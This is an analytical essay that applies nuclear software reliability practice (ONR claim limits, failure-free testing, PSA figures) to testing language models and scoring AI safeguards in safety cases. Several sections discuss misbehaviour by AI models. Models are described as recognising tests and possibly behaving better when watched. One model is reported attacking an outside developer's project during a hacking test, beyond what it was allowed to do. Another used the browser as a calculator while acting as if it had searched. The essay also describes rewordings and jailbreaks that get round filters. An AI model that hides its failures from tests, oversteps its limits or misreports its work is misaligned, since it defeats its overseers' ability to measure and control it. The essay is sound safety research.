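Risk analysts often put cautious licensing figures for software into a PSA whose other figures are best estimates. Consultants reviewing the field for ONR examined 52 documents and held two workshops in 2022, one with industry and one with inspectors. They found that operators usually reduced the cautious figures only where these caused problems.

One cautious figure can distort the whole analysis. Suppose a protection system's software has passed 46,050 tests, which support a pfd of 10 in 100,000 at 99% confidence or 1.5 in 100,000 at 50%, and the best estimate for its hardware is 2 in 100,000.

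| | With the 99% figure for software | With the 50% figure for software |
|---|---|---|
| Total pfd | 12 in 100,000 | 3.5 in 100,000 |
| Share due to software | 83% | 43% |
| Reduction in the total if hardware failures are halved | 8% | 29% |

The 99% figure makes a worthwhile hardware improvement look almost pointless, so caution about the software could lead the operator to forgo it and leave the plant less safe than it could have been.

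Inspectors of control systems and PSA analysts combine figures differently. The inspectors told the September workshop that if hardware and software each have a pfd of 1 in 1,000, they regard the whole system as 1 in 1,000 too, because the software figure is so uncertain. They thought that anything more precise than a power of ten would invite scrutiny. A PSA program adds the two figures and gets 2 in 1,000. Analysts who start with a claim for the whole system therefore have to divide it between hardware and software, or the model will produce a higher pfd than the one claimed.

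The control inspectors agreed that risk analysts need more realistic figures, but worried that these could become a "back door" for weaker claims in licensing. In particular circumstances, ONR already allows a PSA to use a best estimate below 1 in 10,000 while the licensing claim stays at that limit.

The consultants proposed several changes to ONR's guidance for risk analysts:

- Analysts should divide a control system into parts, such as sensors, processors and software, instead of representing it as a single event. The risk model for Hinkley Point C already does this.
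- They should vary the software figures to see how much the plant's risk depends on them. Setting the figures to zero can reveal other risks that software failures had hidden.
- They should normally assume that a software fault disables every identical channel, but for simple devices they might justify a lower probability of joint failure.
- ONR should explain how independent checks can support a best estimate, since risk analysts have little idea how much weight each check deserves.

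Participants in the September workshop also discussed making 50% figures the default and using 95% figures as a sensitivity check, which would reverse the usual practice. Failure-free tests can supply a 50% figure, but few systems have undergone enough of them, and the consultants found no accepted method for the rest. They did note that EDF had used operating experience to justify better figures for equipment in its existing plants.

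A 50% figure (the median) can also be too optimistic, because the chance of failure on the next demand is the average pfd, which for the Idaho system was 67 times the median. The gap is smaller when the evidence is strong. With a uniform prior and 46,050 successes, the average is 2.2 in 100,000 and the 50% figure is 1.5 in 100,000. According to notes from the industry workshop, ONR's guides did not mention averages and left analysts to choose. Guidance that only replaced 99% figures with 50% ones could lead analysts to underestimate risk instead of overestimating it.

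### Does the limit discourage better evidence?

The best argument for a fixed limit is that passing more tests doesn't remove doubts about the specification, the test oracle and the list of demands. Without a limit, an operator with enough simulators could claim a probability of failure on demand of 1 in a million without accounting for these doubts. Inspectors would have to challenge the figure without an agreed method for calculating a better one.

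A limit also improves the design of the plant. Littlewood and colleagues valued it because it can make designers recognise the need for a second system of a different kind. An operator who needs a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, but can claim only 1 in 10,000 for the computers, must get the remaining reliability from another system. This second system protects the plant even if everyone has misjudged the software. The study group also wanted the plant to need less reliability than the operator tries to demonstrate, which leaves a margin for error.

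However, the limit gives the operator of a class 1 system little reason to gather more evidence once it can support a pfd of 1 in 10,000. An operator that runs 460,515 failure-free tests can claim no lower pfd in licensing than one that runs 46,050, even if it adds a formal proof. The extra evidence only increases confidence in the same figure. The limit is also the same for a trip program of a few hundred lines as for one of 100,000 lines. Littlewood and Strigini raised much the same objection to any single limit.

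Several factors weaken this disincentive. The operator can use the extra tests to support a lower best estimate in the PSA, and better evidence can still allow a stronger licensing claim in classes 2 and 3. Many plants would also gain little from a stronger claim for the computers, because a hardware back-up already supplies the reliability they need. A stronger claim would help more at a plant whose main system has to deal with some events alone, as at Sizewell B.

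The more serious weakness is that nobody has specified what would justify a claim beyond the limit. The study group called in 1998 for research into what would make software acceptable below 1 in 10,000. Twenty-five years later, ONR still promised in its guide only to assess any such case on its merits. ONR could keep the limit as the normal rule and publish conditions for an exception, such as a very simple program, a proof of its trip functions and an oracle that does not depend on the specification. At present, an operator cannot know, before paying for all three and several hundred thousand tests, whether ONR would accept even 1 in 20,000.

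## What testing can show about the failure rates of AI systems

The formula that gives 46,050 tests for a reactor protection system applies to any software, including AI. A language model, for example, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks by generating text. If testers draw N queries at random from real use and the model fails on none of them, its failure rate is below 4.6/N at 99% confidence. A million queries without a failure therefore support an upper bound of 4.6 failures per million queries.

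A bound of 4.6 failures per million queries is more than 20 times stricter than the strongest claim ONR accepts for a single computer-based protection system, but at a billion queries a day it still allows 4,600 failures a day. OpenAI's ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, a figure cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). To be 99% confident that it fails less than once a day on average, testers would need 11.5 billion failure-free tests, or 4.6 days of that traffic. By Littlewood and Wright's formula, a million successes give an even chance of handling the next million messages without a failure, and ChatGPT's users send that many in about 35 seconds. A reactor protection system, by contrast, faces far more demands in testing than in the plant.

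AI systems are easy to test many times. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight kinds through each of three small models. For a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, running enough tests is usually easier than choosing realistic queries and recognising bad answers. Testers also need a separate rate for each kind of failure, since 4,600 wrong dates a day matter much less than 4,600 sets of instructions for making a poison.

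### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a clearer measure of failure than chatbots, and a long public record. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, driverless cars would have to cover 3.0/1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles, without a death. That would take a hundred test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

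The figures that Waymo, an American robotaxi company, publishes for its five cities add up to 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. Even with no deaths, this would be just short of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated is needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the cars had a lower death rate than human drivers.

Less severe crashes provide stronger evidence because they are more common. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a difference of 55 crashes. These figures imply about 3 crashes for Waymo, compared with 58 for human drivers. If the estimate for human drivers is right, we can be 99% confident that Waymo's true rate is at most 17% of theirs.

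The result holds only for the roads in the record. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The record may also combine many versions of the software, whereas *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the test evidence for a reliability claim to come from a single version. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's earlier road tests, during which the software changed. They recommended using the models to help plan tests, provided that analysts check and correct the predictions.

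Zhao and colleagues also used conservative Bayesian inference to take account of what engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. Suppose an assessor starts out 90% confident that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. After about 76 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% confident that it is below the human rate. An assessor who starts out only 50% confident would need 300 million miles, which is more than the classical method requires.

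The 90% is hard to justify. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining confidence in a safety-critical system. An assessor therefore has less evidence for a strong starting belief about a learned driving system than about a simple trip program.

### Users who look for failures

The demands on a chatbot come from people, whose habits change, while those on a plant's protection system come from physical events. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). For a typical kind, the rate varied more over the life of one model than it changed when OpenAI replaced that model with the next. Some of the variation may have come from OpenAI's adjustments to the service.

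Some users also want the model to fail and can try repeatedly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests without special tricks. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each. After 10,000 randomly varied answers to each request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

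The failure rate also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another AI system rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. Someone who sent that rewording 1,000 times would have a 78% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

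The usual reasoning about operational profiles fails when an attacker chooses the inputs. A query that makes up one in a billion ordinary messages adds almost nothing to the average failure rate, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly. The bound on the failure rate under a changed profile grows with the increase in a class's share of demands, so in this case it becomes too large to be useful. A failure rate estimated from sampled traffic describes ordinary use and needs to be accompanied by separate evidence about attackers.

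### Deciding what counts as a failure

The test oracle for a protection system checks whether the reactor trips in time. For an AI system, nobody has a complete specification of a good answer to every question, so testers usually have another AI model judge the answers. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.75 or more as failures. They warn that such judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that the judges miss.

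False alarms become a serious problem when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 1 query in 100,000, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 1 good answer in 1,000. Among a million answers, the judge flags 9 of the 10 failures and about 1,000 good answers, so the apparent failure rate is about 100 times too high. People can reread the flagged answers, but to find the one failure the judge missed, they would have to reread the other 999,000, which would take about eight years of full-time work at a minute each. Much of the work of testing has therefore moved from running the tests to judging the answers.

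### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have come closest to testing a language model on its operational profile. They took conversations between users and an existing model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. A new model then wrote the next reply, and an AI grader checked it for misbehaviour. The team used the resulting rates as forecasts and compared them with the rates in real use after release. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

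Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecast got the direction right in 84% of cases. For the categories of banned content, it did so in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a standard test made of deliberately difficult prompts. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often it used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

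Most of the large errors came from differences between the test environment and the real service, such as how the model's tools behaved. Errors in what nuclear engineers call the operational profile, the mix of inputs expected in use, mattered less. Without the differences in environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was no less accurate on average than replaying conversations, because many rates barely changed. Replaying conversations helped mainly with the rates that did change, which developers most need to know about.

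OpenAI can check its forecasts within weeks, while a nuclear operator might wait centuries for enough real demands to check a probability of failure on demand (pfd). But the check covers only fairly common failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of a million. Old conversations also don't include the new kinds of requests people will make of a more capable model.

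### Models that recognise tests

Equipment sometimes behaves differently under test, as the Turkey Point sequencers did when their self-test was running. A language model can detect from a query's content that it is probably being tested. Williams and colleagues used a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each traditional kind of test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Typical clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

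If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the usual bound is too optimistic. Let r be the share of tests it recognises, and u the share of real conversations it mistakes for tests. Assume the worst, that it never fails when it believes it is in a test, and otherwise fails at some rate q. Failures then occur at a rate of (1 − r)q in testing and (1 − u)q in use, so after N tests without failure

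failure rate in use ≤ [(1 − u)/(1 − r)] × 4.6/N.

The next table applies this to a million failure-free tests, using OpenAI's detection rates. Williams and colleagues found that detection rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use, so they were at most 14%.

| Tests | Share recognised | Worst-case bound at 99% confidence | Failures allowed per day at a billion queries |
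|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from real use | 5.4% | 4.6 in a million | 4,600 |
| Replayed conversations | up to 14% | 5.1 in a million | 5,100 |
| Traditional, least recognisable | 98.9% | 400 in a million | 400,000 |
| Traditional, most recognisable | 100% | none | no limit |

This is a worst case, because a model that can recognise a test may not behave differently in one. It is harder to measure whether models do behave differently. The best recent evidence comes from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, during a hacking test in which it had internet access, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the project of a software developer uninvolved in the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions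 that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. The share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider ranged from 0% to 60%, with Mythos 5 the highest. Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned that the challenge might be a test of its alignment (whether it respects the limits people set) in only 2% of its runs. Newer Anthropic models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs, but their reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test much more often, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

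A model's recognition that it is being tested can also raise the measured failure rate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might hold back if it believed the target was real. Testers still can't safely discount such failures, because Mythos 5 described its real target in the July incident as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

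Questioning a model is no substitute for observing its behavior. In reconstructions of the incident, six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where their answers to direct questions indicated that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the wording of the question.

The simulated challenges also show that one version's record is a poor guide to the next. The attack rate rose from 0% to 7% to 32% across three successive OpenAI models, and fell from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

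### Estimating failures too rare to observe

If failures are too rare to appear in a random sample, testers can use importance sampling, which means sampling the dangerous cases more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose the inputs that trigger a failure make up 1 in a million real inputs, and testers find an altered mixture in which they make up 1 in 10. A thousand samples would then produce about 100 failures. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, because the altered mixture makes it 100,000 times as common. The estimated failure rate is 100/100,000 divided by 1,000, or 1 in a million. This takes a thousand tests instead of several million.

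Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with a method that needs no examples of failure. This method splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. It can turn 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the result is right only if the two parts vary independently. They tested both methods on single words or word fragments that the model produced for between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

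Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest outputs and so gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method tended to give estimates that were too high. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which nobody would know for a real system.

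Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into stages, so that an event with a chance of 1 in a million might become six steps, each with a chance of 1 in 10. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it did better than recombination on two of the three small models and about equally well on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. An assessor worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer recombination for that reason.

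Other researchers have applied these ideas to larger models, one query at a time. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the results. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outside testers of commercial models often lack. Liu and colleagues leave the model unaltered and generate many answers in parallel. At intervals, they copy the unfinished answers that seem most likely to turn out badly, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights to compensate.

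Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average, whatever rule is used to choose which answers to copy, but a single estimate can still be far from the true rate. For example, a method that gave zero in 99 runs out of 100, and 100 times the true rate in the other, would also be correct on average. When ordinary sampling finds no failures in N answers, the result supports an upper bound of 4.6/N on the failure rate. An estimate of zero from one of the newer methods supports no such bound unless the assessor can show that the search would have found failures if there were any.

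### Forecasting the worst query

All of these methods measure risk for inputs or queries that the testers have specified. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the risk from queries that nobody has tested. They estimated each test query's chance of producing a bad answer, which can be well above zero even if the model has never failed on that query. They then looked at how the highest of these chances grows as the number of queries increases.

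In the model, if p is the chance that the worst of n queries gets a bad answer, the logarithm of 1/p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if that chance is 1 in a million for the worst of 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000, the number of zeros falls from six to four. The forecast then multiplies the number of zeros by the same factor, two-thirds, for each further tenfold increase in n. The last column shows the forecast if the second measurement is 1 in 32,000 instead.

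| Number of queries | Worst query, if 1 in 10,000 at 1,000 queries | Worst query, if 1 in 32,000 at 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 340 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | 1 in 79 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 2.2 | 1 in 6.3 |

Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest chances in each test set, and mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases involving misuse. Across all their tests of this kind, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. These are respectable best estimates, but they fall far short of the 95 to 99% confidence that ONR expects of a bound.

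Jones and colleagues' forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, and the test and deployment queries came from the same source. A deployment of a billion queries is a million times larger than a test set of 1,000. Jones and colleagues thought their method could extend that far, since it needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. They did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt.

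Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their own estimates and found them reliable, but their test was easier. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set and a "deployment" set, so almost every query in the deployment set was a paraphrase of one in the test set.

Extrapolation therefore overcomes the limit on the number of tests, but it assumes that the pattern among observed queries continues among much rarer ones. In the example above, the two measurements at 1,000 queries differ by a factor of about three, which is easily within the error of a small sample. The first implies that about 2.4 billion queries will include one that fails more often than not, and the second implies that this will take 2.5 trillion. If all the queries came from the same source at ChatGPT's rate, such a query would appear within a day of release under the first forecast and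 almost three years later under the second.

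## Whether limits on reliability credit would suit AI safeguards

Because testing cannot rule out rare failures, developers add safeguards to language models. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, block some requests with an input filter before the model sees them, and use a monitor to check its answers. In a safety case for the whole system, developers have to state how much each safeguard reduces the risk. They could adopt the nuclear claim limit, which caps the reliability credit for a system however well it does in tests, because more tests do not reduce doubts about the specification and the test oracle.

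### How a limit would work

A credit limit for AI safeguards could consist of two rules. Developers may not assume in a safety case that any single safeguard misses fewer than 1 in 100 harmful requests, and they may not give a group of safeguards more credit than its best safeguard would get alone. A developer who wants more credit would have to present stronger evidence that independent reviewers accept.

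Suppose a chatbot has two filters, and each misses 1 in 100 harmful requests. Multiplying the figures suggests that 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If a tenth of the requests that pass the first filter also pass the second, the true figure is

1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

The limit would keep the claim at 1 in 100, which is ten times too cautious in this case, while multiplication is ten times too optimistic.

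The requests that two filters miss can overlap much more than this. Suppose 99% of harmful requests are plainly worded, and each filter misses 1 in 1,000 of them. The other 1% use a disguise, such as a cipher, and each filter misses 90% of those. Each filter then misses about 1% of all harmful requests. Even if the filters fail independently on requests of the same kind, both miss 81% of the disguised ones, so about 1 harmful request in 123 gets past the pair. The second filter adds almost nothing, and the limit of 1 in 100 is nearly right.

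Developers can discover such an overlap by testing the filters together. If none of 4,603 representative harmful requests gets past the pair, the result supports a joint miss rate below 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, without assuming that the filters fail independently. The overlapping filters in the second example would let about 37 of those requests through. Under the rule against multiplying, a developer can therefore still earn credit for a second filter by running this joint test.

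### How published safety cases count safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Its safeguards include refusal training, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks (ways of getting round the safeguards). To measure how well the safeguards work, the developer pays a red team to try to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long this takes.

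The developer then estimates how many people the delay would discourage. Let a be the number of attempts a year to cause the harm, D the average damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of the time people will spend on an attempt, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Safeguards affect R through p(t), because evading them adds time to an attempt that would otherwise have taken 30 days. The risk that the assistant adds is R with the assistant minus R without it.

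Suppose 100 novices a year make an attempt. Without safeguards, they need 30 days to get all the answers they need, and each novice who gets them has a 10% chance of success. If 60% would persist for 30 days, six attempts a year succeed. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days and only 5% would persist for 90, one attempt succeeds every two years, a twelvefold reduction. If 15% would persist, the reduction is only fourfold. Testing the safeguards cannot show whether 5% or 15% is right, because the estimates of persistence come from a survey of experts.

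The red team faces most of the safeguards together, so the method does not depend on them failing independently. Account bans are an exception, because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. The main team keeps its accounts but takes a time penalty for each ban it would have incurred. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks.

Clymer and colleagues already avoid multiplying miss rates. But their main argument sets no maximum credit, so a red team's failure to make progress for months could support a very large reduction. They describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they worry that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms.

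A limit on reliability credit would affect only the AI safety cases that rely on safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes these from cases that rely on a model being unable to cause the harm, which need no credit for safeguards.

Putting numbers on confidence is difficult even in the first kind. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found it challenging for an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks, although the attempt improved the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they used language models as the panel in a Delphi exercise, which collects expert opinion over several structured rounds. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and copies of one model probably share many errors. If the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of 0.9,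 even an unlimited panel provides no more information than about 1.1 independent experts.

Barrett and colleagues followed a general method for safety arguments proposed in *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020). The method calls for deductive steps, in which the conclusion must follow from the stated premises. Two miss rates of 1 in 100 do not by themselves imply a joint rate of 1 in 10,000, so the developer would have to state independence as a separate claim and support it with evidence. This gives much the same protection as the rule against multiplying, without setting a fixed number, provided that reviewers are willing to reject weak evidence.

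### What nuclear regulators say about AI

Nuclear regulators are more sceptical of AI than a limit of 1 in 100 would suggest. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), states that nobody yet has a way to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. The regulators consider most AI systems too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. The reliability may instead have to come from the rest of the design, such as independent layers of protection or conventional equipment that restricts the AI's outputs. The paper offers principles and imposes no requirements.

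The statement about failure probability seems too strong, since the formula for failure-free tests applies to AI too. If an AI system that looks for defects in X-ray images found all of 459 representative defects, we could be 99% confident that its miss rate was below 1 in 100. Finding that many defects is the harder part. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on a project with nuclear companies, notes that examples can be scarce because manufacturing quality is high.

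ONR also commissioned research from Adelard, a safety consultancy. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) concludes that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software. An operator would have to show that the AI's failures are harmless, that something else prevents them from causing harm, or that the AI removes larger risks than it adds.

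Adelard found that some monitors used to catch AI failures have the same weaknesses as the AI itself. A monitor that checks for signs of uncertainty inside the AI is usually part of it or depends on its outputs. Adelard also warns against treating an AI system's stated confidence as a probability. According to Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), the amount of risk reduction that monitors can achieve is still a topic for research. A credit limit would cap this amount.

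ONR's position has become slightly more favourable. In its sandboxing report, ONR accepts that research has found no suitable way to assure AI where failure would have significant consequences, but it now sees signs that good system design may be enough in some applications. Under a 2024 policy, ONR applies the same principles to AI as to any other technology, so the limit of 1 in 10,000 presumably covers AI too. An international project has developed a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

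### Where AI differs from reactor protection

ONR's limits come with expected development methods, but no equivalent methods exist for AI safeguards. Adelard judges that AI standards are too immature to be a solid basis for assessment, and suggests that more detailed structured arguments might replace the two legs of a British safety case. Until a mature standard exists, a credit limit would depend almost entirely on tests of the finished safeguard.

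A defender of the limit could reply that British inspectors also chose 1 in 10,000 by judgement. But the inspectors attached many engineering conditions to that figure. A regulator with less to rely on could reasonably choose a weaker limit for AI, perhaps 1 in 10.

Attackers who adapt are a more serious problem, because they can make even a cautious limit too optimistic. They can use a disguise more often once they find that it works, whereas reactor faults do not become more common when the protection system handles them badly. If the disguise in the earlier example spread until half of all harmful requests used it, the two filters together would miss 41% of harmful requests, about 40 times the rate implied by a credit of 1 in 100.

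Credit for an AI safeguard should depend on how quickly the developer responds to new attacks. Suppose a filter normally misses 1 in 100 harmful requests, but once a year somebody publishes a jailbreak that always works, and every attacker uses it until the developer blocks it. The share of harmful requests the filter misses that year then depends on how long the developer takes to block the jailbreak.

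| Time to block the jailbreak | Average miss rate over the year |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 79 |
| 1 week | 1 in 35 |
| 1 month | 1 in 11 |
| 3 months | 1 in 4 |

If the response takes a month, even a perfect filter would miss 1 in 12 on average. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer a month, which they call arbitrary. They justify it with a simulation in which the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level after safeguards collapse, because a novice needs a long time to carry out the harm. They leave faster kinds of harm as an open problem.

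Quick repairs also make it harder to keep the evidence up to date. The safeguards in the example learn from newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, but Adelard expects any change to an AI component's training to require complete revalidation. A developer could run 459 tests on a filter every day, but these would mostly cover jailbreaks the testers already knew.

It is also unclear what should count as a demand. If a filter misses 1 in 100 harmful requests and each try is independent, someone who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. If the developer bans accounts after five blocked requests, the chance falls to 4.9% per account. Someone who needs 20 answers would have to send 2,000 requests on average. The risk from a given miss rate therefore depends on what the person needs and how often they can try.

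Counting whole attempts at harm would solve this problem but make testing much slower. Clymer and colleagues define an attempt as more than two weeks' effort by a novice with less than $30,000. To show with 99% confidence that at most 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, a red team would have to fail 459 times in a row. At two weeks each, these attempts would take nearly 18 person-years. Showing that at most 1 in 10 succeeds would take 44 failures in a row, or about 1.7 person-years, which is another reason to prefer the weaker limit. Either result would apply only to attackers no better than the red team.

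Finally, a reactor operator who reaches the limit on reliability credit for computer-based systems can add a simple hard-wired system. A chatbot usually has no such alternative, because no simple circuit can judge whether an answer about chemistry would help somebody make a weapon. Adelard thinks a conventional system is unlikely to provide redundancy for an AI component, because anyone who could build one to do the same job would use it instead of the AI.

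Some barriers are simple because they restrict what the AI can do without having to judge its output. Mythos 5 attacked an outside developer's project during the British hacking test, which it could not have done without an internet connection. In a plant, a mechanical stop can keep a valve within safe limits whatever command the AI sends. Such barriers deserve separate credit because they do not share the AI's errors of judgement, though they also make the AI less useful.

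### What nuclear experience supports

Nuclear experience most strongly supports the rule against multiplying the failure probabilities of two safeguards. Some inputs are difficult for both of two AI filters, just as some inputs are difficult for separately written programs. Training the filters on similar examples, or building them from the same model, gives them more weaknesses in common. Developers could adopt the rule against multiplying now, since testing safeguards together requires no new theory.

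Support for a fixed number is much weaker. Nuclear practice provides no basis for applying either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 to a safeguard under deliberate attack. The credit would also have to lapse when a new jailbreak appeared, whereas a reactor's claim limit does not have to lapse in this way.

The limit would also affect AI developers differently from reactor operators. A developer that needs a thousandfold reduction in risk, but can claim only a hundredfold, may have no second system to add and would have to restrict access, remove the dangerous capability or delay release. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer writes the safety case and decides whether to release the model, so it would have a strong incentive to accept its own evidence for an exception to the limit. The limit would therefore have little effect unless reviewers could refuse such exceptions.

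Those reviewers could avoid one weakness of the British limit by publishing the conditions for an exception in advance. For example, they could require outside testers to attack all the safeguards together, count whole attempts instead of single requests, and repeat the tests after every major change.
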